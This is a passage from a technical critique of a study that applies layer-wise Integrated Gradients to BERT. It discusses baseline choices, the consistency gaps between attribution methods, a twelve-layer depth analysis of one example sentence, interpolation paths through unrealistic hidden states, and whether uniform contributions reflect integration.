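| Own token | Own token, self term filled in | 0.239 |
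| Own token, self term filled in | Own token, self term filled in | 0.784 |
| Own token, self term filled in | Zero | 0.791 |

The second-smallest gap in each group comes from changing only the baseline for the head outputs, from zero to their values at the start of the own-token path. This shifts the average by at most about 0.001, less than changing the baseline for the attention part does.

If two lists agreed except that one assigned 15% of the total to a different word, the gap between them would be about 0.21. A gap of 0.77 corresponds to moving about 54% of the total. But Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing gaps across the three groups, because the whole-layer baseline determines both the reference and its scale. The gap of 0.214 therefore doesn't show that the own-token baseline describes BERT more accurately than the zero baseline.

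The residual connection probably explains much of the difference. When Suzuki and colleagues measure the second part of a layer, they hold the residual copy of the old hidden state fixed, so the recombined contributions include only what arrives through attention. With a zero baseline for the whole layer, the residual copy grows along the path and counts as the word's own contribution. If the whole layer gave a word 80% of its own output and the recombined version gave it 10%, with the rest spread evenly over 25 other words, the gap would be

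$$\sqrt{0.7^2 + 25 \times 0.028^2} \approx 0.71$$

With the own-token baseline, the word's own contribution is zero in both calculations, so it no longer makes their results differ. The best match therefore comes from leaving out the word's own contribution, which Kobayashi and colleagues found to be the largest part of the layer.

These results don't test what different layers do. The gap measures whether two ways of dividing up the same calculation agree, and they could agree perfectly whether the layer linked neighbouring words or words at opposite ends of the sentence. The average also combines all 12 layers. Agreement doesn't show that either calculation identifies the words that matter, since both could contain the same error. Hao and colleagues, who applied Integrated Gradients to attention weights, also tested their scores by removing heads from the model. Accuracy fell drastically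 when they removed the two highest-scoring heads in every layer, but much less when they chose the heads by average attention.

### Twelve panels for one sentence

The evidence about depth comes from one sentence, which attributes a firm's "drop in net" to weaker revenue from transactions for its own account, "a decline of 19%". For this sentence, Suzuki and colleagues plotted whole-layer contributions, computed with the zero baseline, in 12 panels numbered 0 to 11. Each panel shows how much each hidden state entering a layer contributes to each one leaving it, with larger circles for larger contributions. Red circles show a word's contribution to its own position, and blue circles show the contributions of other words.

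In layer 1 (panel 0), the contributions are concentrated on the word itself and its neighbours. Around layer 5 (panel 4), distant, related words such as "a decline of 19%" contribute increasingly to the phrase about the firm's drop in net. In layers 10 to 12 (panels 9 to 11), the contributions are more uniform across the sentence. Suzuki and colleagues interpret this as a progression from local organisation to longer semantic and syntactic links, and then to sentence-wide integration.

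They call this reading qualitative, list that as a limitation, and leave it to future research to quantify how a layer's role depends on its depth. They also consider the reading consistent with the local-to-global order that others have reported from attention weights. That order is much less regular in BERT than the three stages suggest.

Panel 4 shows a link between "drop" and "decline", which are 14 positions apart, counting the dash between them. The words refer to different falls, one in profit and the other in revenue, but they are similar in meaning. Clark and colleagues found their best head for coreference in the same layer, layer 5, and it seemed to match synonyms. The link may come from that head. If so, it appears in layer 5 because of the type of relation, not the distance between the words.

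Measuring the trend would require little extra computation. For the consistency test, Suzuki and colleagues had already calculated the whole-layer contributions for all 1,700 sentences, including with the zero baseline. They could turn these into an average distance for each layer:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} |c_{ij}|\,|i-j|}{\sum_{i \neq j} |c_{ij}|}$$

The absolute values are necessary because some contributions are negative. Leaving out $i = j$ prevents changes in the residual share from looking like changes in distance. Researchers should also leave out special tokens. Since the treebank marks grammatical links, they could also check whether long and short instances of the same relation peak in different layers.

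As of October 2026, no later version of *LIG* or follow-up to it seems to quantify the shift. *Explainable AI* (2026), which appeared four months before *LIG*, has a similarly named method with a different purpose. This method, Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, combines layer-wise Integrated Gradients with gradients of the attention weights to explain why a model chose a particular class.

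The most comparable measurements are still those of Hao and colleagues, who found that links between words grew steadily longer with depth on single texts but not on sentence pairs. Their method measures something slightly different, because it scores links by their effect on a fine-tuned model's final answer.

### How the sentence and the baseline affect the picture

This example explains a fall in profit by a fall in revenue, so it contains two related phrases far apart. A sentence without such a pair might have a different middle stage, with nothing similar in layer 5. In the 13-word sentence about the film, no two words are more than 12 positions apart, which leaves much less room for a visible shift from near to far. A single example also can't show how much the pattern varies between sentences.

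The own-token baseline would remove every red circle, unless one filled in the missing terms. It could also change the blue circles, because it multiplies each word's gradients by the difference between that word's hidden state and the output word's. The example sentence contains "revenue" twice, and if the two hidden states are similar, the second "revenue" would get little credit for its effect on the first, even if a head attends to it strongly.

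This could make the average distance rise with depth even if the layers still moved information over the same distances. If mixing makes the hidden states of neighbouring words more alike in each successive layer, their contributions to each other would shrink under the own-token baseline, and distant words would account for a growing share of the total. Comparing average distances under both baselines would show whether the rise depends on the choice of baseline.

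### Paths through hidden states that BERT never produces

A separate problem is that the straight path may pass through inputs unlike any the model has encountered. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that points between an input word's vector and the baseline need not resemble the vectors of real words, so the gradients there may be misleading. They replaced the straight line with a path through real words, which did better than Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) likewise looks for real words near evenly spaced points on the line.

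Suzuki and colleagues cite this problem as a limitation of their own method. It is harder to solve in deeper layers, where there is no fixed vocabulary of hidden states from which to choose replacements. It may also be more serious there, because layer normalisation puts the numbers in each hidden state on a standard scale just before the state enters a BERT layer. But halfway along the path from zero, all the numbers are half their usual size.

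Halfway along the path, the queries and keys are both halved, so the attention scores computed from them are a quarter as large, ignoring the constants that BERT adds to the queries and keys. If one word normally scores 4 points higher than another, it gets about 55 times as much attention ($e^4$). At the halfway point, the difference is 1 point and it gets only about 2.7 times as much. At the zero baseline, attention is uniform. The contributions are therefore computed partly from a stretch of the path where the head is much less selective than when BERT reads the sentence, which can make them look more evenly spread than they should. This effect isn't limited to deep layers, but it can be stronger in some layers than in others.

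Normalisation may also concentrate most of the change at the beginning of the path. If a layer only normalised its input, hidden states at a tenth of their normal size would give the same output as full-sized ones, so almost all the change would occur in the first few steps. Suzuki and colleagues typically use 32 evenly spaced steps, which could miss part of such a jump. Checking completeness separately in each layer would show whether 32 steps are enough.

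A mask token may be a more natural baseline than zeros. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends it because a language model has learned to process sentences in which masks replace words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument for a model trained to predict masked tokens at every position, and considers zero vectors and padding tokens unsuitable for models without such training. In BERT's layers, the equivalent baseline for a word would be the hidden state at its position when a mask replaces it in the input.

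But masks replaced only about 12% of tokens during BERT's training, so a text made entirely of masks would also be unfamiliar. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* reduces this problem by moving one word at a time while the others keep their actual values. However, the contributions may then not add up to the total change. For the product of 2 and 3, moving either number from 0 to its actual value while the other stays fixed gives a contribution of 6, so the two contributions add up to 12 instead of 6.

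### Whether a uniform spread means integration

The claim about the final stage depends on interpreting uniform contributions as integration. Contributions might be spread widely if a layer combined all the words into a representation of what the sentence means. But they would also be uniform if the layer's heads didn't distinguish between words, as seems to be the case for the broad heads in layer 1. Such heads perform a much simpler operation, adding roughly the same average of the sentence at every position.

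Integrated Gradients can't reliably distinguish interactions between inputs from effects that simply add up. At the input (2, 2), with a zero baseline, both $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ have an output of 4, and the method assigns each input a contribution of 2, even though the effect of each input depends on the other only in the product. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

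A layer can spread contributions more evenly over the sentence without taking more from context. A word's own input could make up a larger share of its output while the rest is spread more evenly over the sentence, and Kobayashi and colleagues did find that BERT's mixing ratio tends to fall with depth.

Researchers could distinguish averaging from integration by changing one distant word and testing whether the effect on a late hidden state depends on the rest of the sentence. In the film example, they could replace "sleep" with "tears" and compare the effect after "puts most viewers to" with the effect after "moves most viewers to". If the layer only averaged the incoming hidden states, using the same weights in both sentences, a given change in the hidden state at "sleep" would have the same effect in both. An effect that depended on the other words would be evidence of interaction. To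 attribute the interaction to a late layer, researchers would have to change the hidden states just below it, because earlier layers may already have combined the words.
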